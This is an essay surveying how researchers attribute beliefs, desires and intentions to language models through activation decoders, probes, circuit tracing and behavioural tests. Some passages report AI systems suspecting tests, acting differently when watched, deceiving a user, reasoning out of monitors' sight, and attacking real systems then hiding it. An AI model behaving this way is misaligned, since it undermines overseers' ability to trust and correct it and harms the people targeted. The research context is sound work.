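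The next step would be to use the swap for steering. In the grid with the locked door, a researcher could rebuild activations from "the agent believes that the door is open" and "the agent wants the door to be open", then add the difference to the activations of an agent heading for the door. If the edit turns belief into desire, the agent should go back for the key. *VERS* (2026) describes a similar technique that replaces the last paragraph of a description to make a reasoning model carry on instead of doubting itself. It does not test whether the edit has to start from a description of the model's actual activation, so an experiment on attitudes should include a version starting from an unrelated description.

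### Asking questions about an activation

Other methods let the researcher ask a question. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes LatentQA (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt), which trains a language model, the decoder, on activations paired with questions and answers. To get the answers, the researchers give the original model a prompt that establishes some fact about the conversation, such as a persona or a goal. The prompt might ask an assistant to construct a paradox about quantum mechanics, for example. The decoder then receives activations from a later part of the conversation and has to answer a question about how the assistant engages the user.

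Training a decoder on prompts that assign goals provides labels for attitudes, but the decoder may learn to call any instruction a goal, including one that the model refuses to follow. Detecting this error would require training examples in which a model refuses an instruction.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) added other training tasks, including classification and predicting the text around an activation. They tested the resulting decoders on material unlike their training data. One test used a model that had learned to play Taboo, where it had to hint at the word "tree" without writing it. From the model's activations, the decoder could identify both the secret word and the aim of the game.

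The oracle might have guessed "tree" from the hints in the Taboo text, as anyone who read enough of them could. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that a decoder can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and then answer from that text alone. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar test of natural language autoencoders, in which the descriptions named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. The user's message was the same for every secret word, so reconstructing it could not have revealed the word, but the model's own hints still could have.

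Questions can also suggest answers to the decoder. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their verbalisers into question-answering decoders, simple wording changes shifted the scores by about 10%. One of their examples compares "Why did the assistant answer with this?" with "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" The second question supplies the motive, so the decoder only has to answer "yes". Another decoder invented a reason involving memorable brand names for an answer about electronic locks. A natural language autoencoder receives no such cue, so a mention of testing in its output is somewhat stronger evidence than a "yes" to "Does the model believe that it is being tested?"

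### Words a model is ready to write

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic described a different method, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. According to a summary in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the lens measures an activation's average effect, across many contexts, on what the model eventually writes. If a pattern generally makes the word "France" more likely, now or later, the lens labels it "France". The method doesn't train a second model to write descriptions. The researchers call the patterns it finds the J-space.

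Anthropic's researchers tested what Claude uses the patterns in its J-space for. Once "France" is active there, they report, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When they blocked the J-space, Claude still conversed normally and recalled simple facts but lost its more complex abilities. The work was inspired by a theory of the human brain in which a small part of the brain's activity becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) discusses the comparison with consciousness, which is a separate question from whether the patterns are beliefs.

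Herrmann and Levinstein list flexible use as one of their requirements for a belief, so the J-space is a sensible place to look for one. But "France" is only a concept, so the researcher would still have to identify the proposition and the attitude. Someone who supposes that the capital of France is Lyon is just as ready to put it into words as someone who believes it. Unlike the verbaliser, the method doesn't use a model to write the description, so there is no risk of such a model adding the word "believes".

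### The model's own reports

The easiest sentences to obtain are those a model writes about itself. Reasoning models write out their steps before answering, and a line such as "this may be a test, so I should be careful" already contains a proposition and an attitude. But such reasoning can be unfaithful, meaning it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. Šekrst and Geld review experiments by Lanham and colleagues (2023), who cut the written reasoning short or added errors to it and found that the answer often stayed the same. In other experiments, models followed a biased hint in the prompt without mentioning it.

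Written reasoning can still reveal what other methods miss. In the blackmail evaluation, Opus wrote that it suspected a test more often than the natural language autoencoder detected such a suspicion. The verbaliser's descriptions didn't mention the suspicion even at tokens right next to where Opus wrote it.

Asking a model about its states raises the question of how it knows them. Binder and colleagues (2025) found that a model could predict its own behaviour more accurately than a second model trained on records of that behaviour, which suggests that a model has some access to itself that others lack. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues propose a stricter standard, by which a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less. They asked models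 about their temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is, and found that the models could seem to introspect by a looser definition while failing this one. A model might notice that its last answer was erratic and infer that the setting was high, but anyone who read the answer could do the same.

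## Checking the attribution against behaviour

Suppose a researcher decodes an activation as "the agent wants to stay dry". She can check this against what the agent does, because agents tend to do what they believe will get them what they want. If the agent also believes that it will rain, it should take an umbrella. If it leaves the umbrella at home, she has probably got either the desire or the belief wrong.

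Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, call beliefs, desires and actions the "intentional triad". If we know two of them, we can often guess the third. For example, we can be fairly sure that a hungry dog wants food, so where it searches indicates where it thinks the food is. With a language model, however, researchers often know only the actions.

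### What an umbrella's price reveals

Suppose an agent will pay up to 2 coins for an umbrella, which is useful only if it rains. If *p* is its credence in rain and *v* is what staying dry in the rain is worth to it, the most it will pay is *p* × *v*. A credence of 0.2 and a value of 10 give 2, but so do a credence of 0.4 and a value of 5. The price determines only the product, so any credence above 0 is consistent with it for some value of *v*.

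The researcher can separate the two with a side bet, by offering the agent a ticket that pays 1 coin if it rains. The agent should pay up to 0.2 coins for the ticket in the first case and up to 0.4 in the second. Dividing 2 by the agent's maximum price gives the value of staying dry.

But the bet measures credence only if a coin is worth the same to the agent whether or not it rains. Agent B below needs taxis when it rains, so coins are worth more to it then.

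| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in rain | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Value of a coin on a dry day | 1 | 1 |
| Value of a coin in the rain | 1 | 4 |
| Value of staying dry in the rain | 4 | 16 |
| Most it will pay for the umbrella | 2 coins | 2 coins |
| Most it will pay for the ticket | 0.5 coins | 0.5 coins |
| Most it will pay for the umbrella once it is raining | 4 coins | 4 coins |

The prospect of a coin if it rains is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to A and 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 to B. The prospect of a coin if it stays dry is worth the same to each of them, and the umbrella is worth 2 to A and 3.2 to B. B's figures are always 1.6 times A's, so the two agents rank all these options identically, and no sale of umbrellas or bet on the weather can distinguish them.

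Using bets to measure a language model's beliefs raises further problems. If the bet is about something the model controls, such as whether its next answer will be in French, the model can win by producing the outcome it bet on. A model also may not care about coins that exist only in a prompt, so the researcher has to know that it wants the prize before using the bet to measure a belief.

### Interpretationism and indeterminacy

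Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions exactly when attributing them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, associate this view with the philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. This view doesn't require the system to be conscious or to have a particular internal state for each belief.

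Lederman and Mahowald consider the idea that language models only pass on what people have written, as libraries and photocopiers do. They argue that even a new sentence can get its meaning from the human text used in training. But a model can also invent a name for something new, and that name can't get its reference from text in which nobody used it for that thing. The model's intentions, if it had any, would explain what the name refers to.

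Chalmers distinguishes two versions of the interpreter's task. Davidson's interpreter has only behaviour to go on, while David Lewis's, in the puzzle about Karl, can use every physical fact, which for a network includes its weights and activations. If A and B only ever bought umbrellas and bet on the weather, Davidson's interpreter could not tell them apart, but Lewis's might find that one network stores 0.5 and the other 0.2.

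W. V. Quine had earlier argued that some questions of interpretation have no right answer. In his best-known example, a linguist hears a speaker say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached part of a rabbit", and both are present whenever either is. Quine thought that incompatible translations could fit everything the speakers would ever say or do, and that no further fact would make one of them correct. This indeterminacy differs from ignorance of a fact that more evidence would reveal.

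Smith and colleagues give a more everyday example. Someone arrives at the office without his keycard and says that he left it at home. He might believe that it is in the bedroom, on a flat surface, in a coat pocket, or some combination of these. There may be no fact about which of these propositions he believes, even though he clearly believes that the card is at home.

### Telling goals from mistakes

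The umbrella calculations assume that the agent chooses well. Real agents make mistakes, so an observer has to work out both what they want and how they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied whether an observer can do this from behaviour alone.

A reward function *R* represents an agent's goals by giving a number to each action in each situation. A planner *P* turns those goals into a policy *π*, which lists what the agent does in every situation. A planner and reward function fit the agent if *P*(*R*) = *π*. The observer is assumed to know the whole policy, so watching the agent for longer can't reveal anything new.

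Any set of goals fits, because there is always a planner that ignores the goals and produces *π*. One might try to rule out such planners by choosing the simplest explanation. Here are four explanations of an agent that usually takes an umbrella when it rains but sometimes forgets.

| What the agent wants | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| To stay dry | Fairly well, with some lapses |
| To get wet | Badly, in exactly the reverse way |
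| Nothing | It follows the policy whatever its goals |
| To do exactly what it does | Perfectly |

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. The last two explanations need little more than the policy itself, so they are among the simplest. The second explanation differs from the first only by two minus signs, one on the goals and one on the planner, so it is about equally simple. These results hold for any reasonable programming language, though someone could contrive one in which the sensible explanation is shortest.

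They also argue, without proving it, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the last two because it has to describe people's mistakes in detail. For example, seeing an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

The choice of explanation matters to anyone trying to help the agent, because a helper who accepted the second one would take its umbrella away. Yet people often agree about what others want, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions", which don't come from observation. Okcu and colleagues made one such assumption when they estimated their agent's values: that it was more likely to choose moves it valued more.

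### How far internal access helps

A 2026 conference abstract, *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, applies Quine's and Davidson's problem to Chalmers's thought log. On an interpretationist view, an agent's attitudes are those that make the best sense of its behaviour and internal organisation. If several incompatible sets of attitudes do this equally well, there is no unique sequence of beliefs and desires to record, and the log will depend on choices the interpreter has already made. The abstract concludes that we must either reject interpretationism or justify constraints, such as ideal rationality, that are strict enough to select one set.

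Requiring ideal rationality would rule out interpreting an agent as wanting to get wet and always failing, but it would also rule out ordinary mistakes. An agent that forgot its umbrella would have to count as not minding the rain that day.

A researcher who can inspect a network's internals can rule out some explanations of its behaviour without assuming that it is ideally rational. A network that stores an action for each situation differs internally from one that predicts how wet each action would leave it and compares the results. The researcher could change the prediction and see whether the choice changes. She could distinguish A from B in a similar way if each network stored its credence separately from its values.

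The reversed explanation also passes this kind of test. Suppose a network gives taking the umbrella a score of 3 and leaving it a score of −3, and always picks the option with the higher score. The researcher could say that the score measures how much the network wants each outcome, or that it measures how much the network dislikes each outcome and the network always picks what it dislikes most. Both descriptions fit the same numbers and the same computation. To reject the second, she has to assume that systems generally pursue what they want. Few people would object to that assumption, but it comes from a view of what wanting is rather than from anything she found in the network.

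The difficulty is more serious if a network stores only the most it will pay, 2, and never computes a credence or a value separately. A credence of 0.2 and a value of 10 then describe it no better than a credence of 0.4 and a value of 5. Even with perfectly separated directions, a researcher would find nothing that favours one description over the other, and an accurate thought log would record only the price.

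### The case for starting with behaviour

Friedman and Duede argue that work on a model's internals can't identify its attitudes without much more evidence about its behaviour. They describe the usual method as taking an internal state, listing what a belief or desire is supposed to do, and checking whether the state does it. For belief, they use Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions. For desire, they take three from Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025):

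- The state has content that can be evaluated against the world.
- It has effects.
- The ordinary generalisations about desire are largely true of it, including the principle linking desire to action.

Friedman and Duede compare this with a longer list of conditions that Cappelen and Dever use. On that list, someone who wants something also tends to enjoy it, think it good, and notice information about whether it will happen. A system needs to meet only enough of these conditions, not all of them. Friedman and Duede suspect that watching what a system does in different situations will be important for checking the conditions, so even complete access to its internals may not be enough.

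Their main argument is that different states can pass the same internal tests. Their example is acceptance, which means treating something as settled when deciding how to act, whether or not one believes it. Someone planning a building might accept that materials will cost the highest possible price, because running out of money would be disastrous. She doesn't believe they will cost that much, and she would use a lower figure if little depended on it. Changing the stakes alone can change what someone accepts, but it shouldn't change what they believe, which should depend on the evidence. Training a truth probe on labelled sentences doesn't require it to distinguish belief from acceptance.

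Friedman and Duede make a similar point about intention. In an experiment on rhyming, a model had selected one word to end a line, but another rhyme still influenced what it wrote. The philosopher Iwan Williams counts this against calling the state an intention, because an intention involves commitment. Friedman and Duede reply that people committed to a plan often keep a second one available and let it affect how they carry out the first. It is hard to judge from one couplet whether the model was doing this.

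They draw on a critique of neuroscience by Krakauer and colleagues (2017), which discusses research on weakly electric fish. These fish change their electrical signals to avoid interfering with one another, and researchers had mapped this response by applying signals to the whole fish. After watching the fish hunt, researchers realised that prey produce much more local signals. When they also applied local signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

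For language models, Friedman and Duede recommend varying the training and standing instructions, the prompts, the available tools and the earlier conversation. They also recommend severe tests, which a system would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis were false. In one study they describe, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked models for opinions on matters such as banning single-use plastics and had them choose between disposable and reusable utensils. Both the stated opinions and the choices shifted after the models had read about the subject or debated it. Friedman and Duede accept that a stated belief may not be a real one, but think the result matters for deciding how to use the models.

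One reply is that researchers can use a probe in more than one setting. They could change the stakes and the evidence separately and record the probe's score each time, which would test for acceptance directly. Friedman and Duede could largely agree, since they want to combine internal tools with behavioural tests. Their objection would then be to how researchers currently use probes.

Another reply is that behaviour has the same weakness Friedman and Duede find in probes. The agent that wants to get wet and always fails would pass every behavioural test that the sensible agent passes, however severe. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, as they acknowledge, and internal evidence would be most useful in that case. Neither kind of evidence can replace the other, but behaviour has an advantage on the many practical questions that don't depend on whether a model has beliefs,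 such as whether a long conversation will change its choices.

### Why clear examples are scarce

To test whether a probe detects an attitude, researchers need cases in which they already know the attitude. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for such cases for strategic deception, which means systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve a goal. They argue that researchers don't yet have the examples they need.

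One difficulty is telling strategy from habit. A dog may whine at the door as if it needs the toilet, then play in the garden. It could be trying to mislead its owner, or it could have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining at an owner who clearly doesn't believe it, habit is more likely. The same doubt applies to a language model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice.

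A model's beliefs may also shift with the context. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and it was very hard to get Gemini to stop claiming this. When other prompts gave it a role, such as a guard whom the President questions about a security breach, telling it to stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again. Smith and colleagues suggest that the first prompt changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case "I am Qwen" was a mistake and not a lie. Gemini might instead have been following instructions, but the prompt "Pretend you are Qwen" didn't have the same effect.

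A model's goals are uncertain too. We can usually assume that an animal wants to eat, escape, fight or mate, but we have no such list for language models. In one test, a user asked a multiple-choice question about viruses, said that the right answer would help him build a biological weapon, and demanded a single letter. Gemma, one of Google's smaller models, gave a wrong letter, then often explained that it was trying to disrupt his plan. It may have wanted both to refuse and to follow the format. Or it may have wanted to deceive him but been unable to keep from explaining.

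Another difficulty is that a chat model acts only by writing. If a man says that it won't rain and then takes his umbrella, his action is evidence that he doesn't believe what he said. When a chat model contradicts itself, the researcher has two statements and no separate action to show which one it believes. Smith and colleagues therefore see promise in studying agents that use tools, although the behaviour of these agents in realistic settings often has more possible explanations.

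Other ways of getting labels also have limits. A model's written reasoning can make an intention to deceive obvious, but a detector tested only on such cases might just be detecting the words. Researchers can also train a model to hold a known false belief, but they then have to check that the training worked. Slocum and colleagues' experiments illustrate that this check requires the same tests of belief as before.

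### Quasi-belief

Chalmers's later notion of quasi-belief lets researchers postpone the question of whether a model really believes anything. A system quasi-believes that p if we can interpret its behaviour, under an appropriate scheme, as that of a system that believes that p. Interpretationists would count this as belief. Quasi-belief is narrower than Chalmers's generalized attitudes, since it depends only on behaviour.

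In Chalmers's view, the quasi-agent we talk to is a virtual entity that belongs to one conversation and its memory. This would make sense of the Gemini experiment, because one quasi-agent could quasi-believe that it is Qwen while another quasi-believes that it is Gemini. But this view leaves less behaviour from which to interpret each quasi-agent.

The notion doesn't depend on what happens inside the system. Congdon objects that ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot that turned people's statements into questions, could count as quasi-desiring to know more about them. He feels that a language model differs from ELIZA in kind, and thinks philosophers will eventually have to determine whether it has beliefs or only quasi-beliefs. Smith and colleagues imagine a more extreme case, a huge table containing a model's answers to every question. The table would have the same quasi-beliefs as the model, although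 it would contain no pattern for a probe to detect.

The definition also leaves open which interpretation scheme to use. If A and B only buy umbrellas and bet on the weather, a scheme that treats coins as equally valuable in all weather gives both a quasi-credence of 0.5 in rain. This quasi-credence predicts every purchase they make, even if B's network stores 0.2.

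## Choosing a conceptual, propositional or algorithmic account

Quasi-belief depends only on behaviour, so a researcher who has looked inside a network may doubt that she needs to attribute beliefs to it. She could instead list the concepts the network represents, or describe its computations step by step. A network trained on the board game Othello is a good case for comparing these accounts, because the moves so far determine the board position.

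### One network described in three ways

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023), whose work both Chalmers and Tsvetkov discuss, trained a network to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without giving it the rules or the state of the board.

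Probes trained on the network's activations could classify each square as black, white or empty with high accuracy. Interventions gave further evidence. Chalmers reports that when researchers change the activations for a black disc on square e4 into those for a white one, the network's moves become more appropriate to a white disc there.

Suppose it is black's turn, there are black discs on d4 and e4, and f4 is empty. Black can't trap anything along this row by playing f4, but could trap e4 if it were white. So if no other line makes f4 legal, and the edit makes the network predict f4, the network is using the edited activations as information about e4.

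A conceptual account would list what the network represents about each disc, such as its square and whether it is "mine" (the player about to move) or "theirs" (the opponent's). A black disc is "mine" on black's turns and "theirs" on white's, so if "mine" scores 1 along some direction and "theirs" scores −1, black and white discs both average 0 over a game. A simple probe for "mine" would then succeed where a simple probe for "black" failed, although a more powerful probe could work out the colour by also using whose turn it is. The conceptual account predicts which probes will work, but a list containing *e4*, *f4*, *mine* and *theirs* leaves out which disc is on which square.

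On a propositional account, the network represents that e4 is black. Because e4 lies on a row, a column and two diagonals, editing the represented colour should affect the network's predictions of legal moves along all of them. If the edit changed predictions along the row but not along the diagonals, it would be misleading to describe the network as representing a single fact about e4. Even if the edit worked along every line, this account would leave out how the network computes the disc's colour from the list of moves.

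An algorithmic account would fill that gap. Tsvetkov cites preliminary work by jylin04 and colleagues (2024), who found signs of many narrow rules in networks trained on Othello. One rule is that if a4 has just been played and there are discs on b4 and c4, then b4, c4 and d4 are now "theirs". This is correct if b4, c4 and d4 were all "mine" and e4 was "theirs". But if c4 was already "theirs", the move at a4 flips only b4, and the rule is wrong about d4.

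Other rules might correct this mistake. If they don't, the algorithmic account predicts which positions will cause it. A propositional account could record the false belief about d4 afterwards but would give no reason to expect it. But someone reading a list of hundreds of such rules could easily miss that together they track a board.

None of these findings shows that the network wants anything. It learned to predict legal moves, not good ones, so its thought log would have no counterpart to "The system wins this game", the first line of Chalmers's chess example. Reliably producing legal moves does not establish that the network wants its moves to be legal, because it would produce the same moves if it were only forecasting what somebody else might play. A researcher could test for a goal of winning using positions with two legal moves, one winning and one losing. A network that tracks only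 legality should show no general preference for the winning move.

The propositional account also depends on facts outside the network. An identical network could be trained on records of a war game in which armies surround towns, with the same rules and move codes as Othello. Its weights and activations would match those of the Othello network, but it would be odd to say that it represents a black disc. Externalists, following the philosopher Hilary Putnam, hold that what a state represents depends partly on its surroundings.

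Chalmers suggests either including the surroundings in the evidence or describing the content more narrowly. For example, the narrower content might be that the side that moved first holds the square in the fifth column and fourth row, which fits both games. An algorithmic account that mentions only units and weights already fits both.

### Whether an algorithm avoids the ambiguity

Propositional work faces ambiguity at more levels than conceptual work does. Tsvetkov argues that algorithmic work avoids this ambiguity altogether, because it maps neither concepts nor propositions directly onto the network's states.

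This is true only of an algorithm without labels. The rule about a4 might read, "If units 12, 40 and 71 are all above 0.5, add 2 to unit 305." A reader can follow this rule without deciding what the units represent, but won't learn anything about Othello from it. Saying that there is a disc on b4, or that d4 is "theirs", is already an interpretation of the units.

Researchers commonly use such labels to explain circuits. Tsvetkov reviews a study by Nikankin and colleagues (2024) of how language models do arithmetic. One unit was active for subtraction problems whose numbers usually give an answer between 150 and 180, and it made answers in that range more likely. Researchers could label it "answers between 150 and 180" or describe the patterns of numbers that activate it, and the two descriptions might lead them to expect different behavior from the unit on an unusual problem.

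Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* says that different teams mapping the features of the same model reported different results. It adds that a feature labelled "God" might be active for any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text. If so, the label is too narrow, and a circuit diagram that includes it would have the same fault.

More than one circuit can also explain the same behaviour. Suppose a network has to report when exactly one of two lamps is on. It has four units, each of which is 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The network answers "exactly one" when the values add up to more than 2.

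| Lamps on | "At least one" plus "not both" | "Only left" plus "only right" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Left | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Right | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both | 1 | 0 | 1 |

To check whether one pair of units is enough, a researcher can fix the other pair at its average. Fixing "only left" and "only right" at a combined 0.5 gives totals of 1.5 and 2.5, and the network still answers correctly every time. Fixing "at least one" and "not both" at a combined 1.5 gives the same totals and the same answers. One researcher could therefore report that the network excludes the two wrong cases, and another that it recognises the two right ones, each with a circuit that reproduces all of the behaviour. Both circuits are easy to find in a network of four units, but nobody can check every possible circuit in a large language model.

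Swapping activations between runs can support a false account if the researcher translates them too freely. Suppose an early layer only copies the states of the lamps, so that (1, 1) means both are on and (1, 0) means only the left one is. A researcher claims that this layer already computes whether exactly one lamp is on. She translates (1, 1) in one run as "left on, lamps the same" and (1, 0) in a second run as "left on, lamps different". She then puts "lamps different" from the second run into the first. The result, "left on, lamps different", translates back to (1, 0), and the network answers "exactly one", as it would if her claim were true.

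The test would succeed for every pair of runs, because her translation compares the lamps itself, so the layer doesn't have to. She couldn't have done this with a single direction, since no weighted sum of the two numbers separates the cases with exactly one lamp on from the other two. Allowing only directions would rule out this trick, but also any features that aren't stored along a line.

Circuits found in language models are also incomplete. Anthropic reported that its method for tracing them in Claude captured only a fraction of the computation, even on short, simple prompts. Some of the mechanisms it found might have been artefacts of the tools. Understanding the circuits took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of tens of words.

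### Whether preparing a rhyme is planning

Anthropic used this method to study Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). One of the best-known results is about how the model writes rhyming verse. According to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Claude decides which word a line should end with, then works out a sentence that leads there.

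In an online discussion of *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, one of the researchers gave a simpler example. When asked what you call someone who studies the stars, Claude answers "An astronomer". To write "An" rather than "A", it must already have information about the next word. The researcher called this "very, very small scale planning".

The algorithmic finding is that the model represents "astronomer" before it writes "An", and that this representation makes "An" more likely. The representation could equally be a prediction or a plan, as in the couplet ending in "rabbit".

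A researcher could test whether the model is aiming at "astronomer" by replacing "An" with "A" and letting it continue. If it wrote "A scientist called an astronomer", it would have found another way to reach the word, as one would expect of a plan. If it wrote "A stargazer", it would have dropped the word as soon as the article no longer fit. The first result would not be decisive, because a model that is simply good at predicting text would also predict that a writer who knows the answer will get to "astronomer" eventually. A more complete circuit diagram would show in more detail how the word affects the sentence, but it would not determine how much flexibility or commitment a state needs before it counts as a plan.

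### Reasons for keeping attitudes

If algorithmic accounts bring back concepts and even attitudes through their labels, one response is to remove the labels and explain everything in terms of units and weights. Chalmers accepts that this may be possible in principle. He gives three reasons for keeping attitudes anyway: people may be unable to understand the full computation, it would let them predict an action without understanding why the system acted, and it could miss generalisations.

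The last reason is easiest to see with two Othello networks that use completely different rules. If both represent e4 as white in the earlier position, both should predict f4. An algorithmic account has to explain each network separately, while the propositional account explains both in the same way. Chalmers describes himself as an explanatory pluralist, meaning he thinks most things have several good explanations, and he grants that algorithmic ones will often predict better.

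Critics doubt that propositions are the natural units of a network. The philosophers Patricia and Paul Churchland regard belief and desire as crude terms inherited from ordinary language. Tsvetkov argues that a researcher who writes that a model "believes" something may only be abbreviating a longer computational explanation. If the network contains only tagged concepts, an account that mentions only those may be more accurate than a propositional one and predict about as well.

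Tsvetkov is also wary of redefining belief to fit what researchers find. A definition far from the ordinary one would lose the advantage of being easy to understand, while a definition close to it would probably require unified states made up of concepts, which researchers have had trouble finding.

Work by Vafa and colleagues (2024), which Tsvetkov reviews, shows that a propositional account can fit a network badly. They trained networks to give directions in Manhattan. One network gave correct routes, but a map reconstructed from its directions contained impossible street orientations and intersections that don't exist. A separate algorithm drew the map, and the network may have represented only which turn to take at each point. If so, it had no beliefs about the whole city, and it would be a mistake to treat the map's errors as its false beliefs about Manhattan.

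In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi quotes a recent claim about individual units that also bears on this dispute. Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire argues that a network's own mechanisms are its legible building blocks. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, often with related smaller ones. He also argues that researchers misread early evidence of superposition, and that units responding to several features had more ordinary causes. thezvi welcomes the work but finds some of the excitement overdone, and warns that the 90% figure is not directly comparable with an earlier figure of 1.7%.

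If Cammarata is right, overlapping directions cause less ambiguity than many researchers thought. But he claims that most units represent a single central concept, which supports the conceptual account more than the propositional one. Someone who knew every unit's central concept would still have to find out how the network combines those concepts.

### The endless thought log

Unlike the other two, propositional accounts also have the problem that a complete thought log would never end if readiness to agree with a claim counts as believing it. Someone who believes that moving the queen to f8 will win seems committed to the claim that either this move will win or the moon is made of cheese. If asked, she could agree on the strength of the first part alone. The same is true of "*p* or *q*" for any *q*, whenever she believes *p*.

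The number of true propositions gets large even if the log mentions only an Othello board. With 64 squares, each black, white or empty, there are 192 simple propositions, and 64 of them are true at any moment. Joining two different simple propositions with "or" gives 10,208 true propositions, and joining three gives 819,904.

Chalmers suggests recording only active attitudes. This would remove most of the trivial combinations, but Tsvetkov objects that it would also remove some attitudes that matter. A harmful stereotype in a model's weights can influence what the model writes without ever becoming an active thought.

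Researchers would also need a way to tell what is active. The Jacobian lens is one candidate, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version. The original averages over many text positions, some of which add a lot of noise. The new version groups similar activations, makes a separate measurement for each group and mostly ignores the groups that give poor results. It more reliably finds the intermediate concepts in a model's reasoning, but concepts would provide only part of each entry in the log.

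Another filter, which Tsvetkov considers, would keep an attitude only if changing it affects the network's processing or behaviour. This would rule out the cheese, but requiring a minimum effect could exclude attitudes whose small effects add up. If ten attitudes each change the probability of an action by 1 percentage point, a threshold of 5 points would exclude them all, although together they might change it by 10. In the network with the lamps, fixing either pair of units at its average leaves every answer the same, so the filter could also exclude both pairs even though the answers depend on them.

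Still, a proposition's effect on behaviour is a better criterion than its form. A log that excluded every proposition containing "or" would omit some useful entries. Playing f4 is legal if it traps a disc in any of eight directions, so an Othello network might well represent that the move traps a disc to the west, to the north or in one of the other six directions. That proposition would affect what the network does, unlike the one about the moon.

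Chalmers also mentions searching for attitudes with queries, such as asking what beliefs or goals led to a decision. Tsvetkov notes that somebody has to choose the questions, that the search could take a lot of computation, and that models often give plausible but misleading reasons. Asking about an attitude may also create it. A model asked whether "*p* or *q*" is true might work it out only then, and a reader of the log could wrongly conclude that this belief had contributed to the earlier decision.

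A compressed log would have one entry for *p* and one general entry for the system's readiness to accept "*p* or *q*" for any *q*. Tsvetkov objects that the general entry wouldn't explain why the system moved its queen to f8 rather than elsewhere. That is true, but the general entry only has to replace entries for *p*'s trivial consequences. The log could still have separate entries for how likely the system thought each move was to win.

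Tsvetkov finds it more promising to deny that networks believe all the consequences of their beliefs. People overlook many consequences, including relevant ones, because they use shortcuts and have limited time. The studies of arithmetic and Manhattan suggest that networks may overlook consequences too. The network that gives good directions might not accept that its routes imply an impossible street. But researchers know much less about networks' shortcuts than about people's, and the shortcuts may vary with the task, so nobody knows how many consequences a network would still believe.

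The length of the log therefore depends largely on whether being ready to accept a proposition is enough to count as believing it. Separating a network's directions perfectly would not answer that question. In practice, researchers could record the attitudes that appear to have affected a decision and leave readers to work out the trivial consequences.

### Matching the account to the question

These accounts don't have to conflict, because people ask different questions about the same network. The table lists the account that seems best suited to each question.

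| Question | Account | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Which subjects does the model represent while it answers? | Conceptual | Directions that respond to those subjects in varied texts |
| Which disc does the network represent on e4? | Propositional | An edit that changes the predicted moves along every line through e4 |
| In which positions will the network make mistakes? | Algorithmic | The rules it uses, tested on positions where they should fail |
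| Does an answer give Anna's belief or the cup's real colour? | Algorithmic | The routers that select one or the other |
| Did an agent think that the server it attacked was part of a test? | Propositional | Changes in its evidence that should change that belief but not its goals |
| Will two differently built agents behave alike in a new situation? | Propositional | Beliefs and goals that predict both agents' behaviour |

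As the question about Anna's cup shows, an algorithmic finding can sometimes answer a question about attitudes.

Major laboratories have moved away from trying to describe the whole algorithm. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) reported that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems in AI safety. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. The team's main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to research that describes models at different levels of abstraction.

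One of Lindsey's reasons is that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that people need to investigate incidents in which AI systems attacked real people and computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey writes that these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which features of the context drove its decisions.

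An algorithmic account may explain what drove a model's decision, but explaining what the model was thinking usually requires an account of its propositional attitudes. For example, an agent that attacked a real server might have believed that the server was part of a test, or it might have recognised that the server was real and attacked it anyway. In the first case, clearer evidence about which systems are real might prevent another attack. In the second, developers would have to change what the agent is willing to do to reach its goals.
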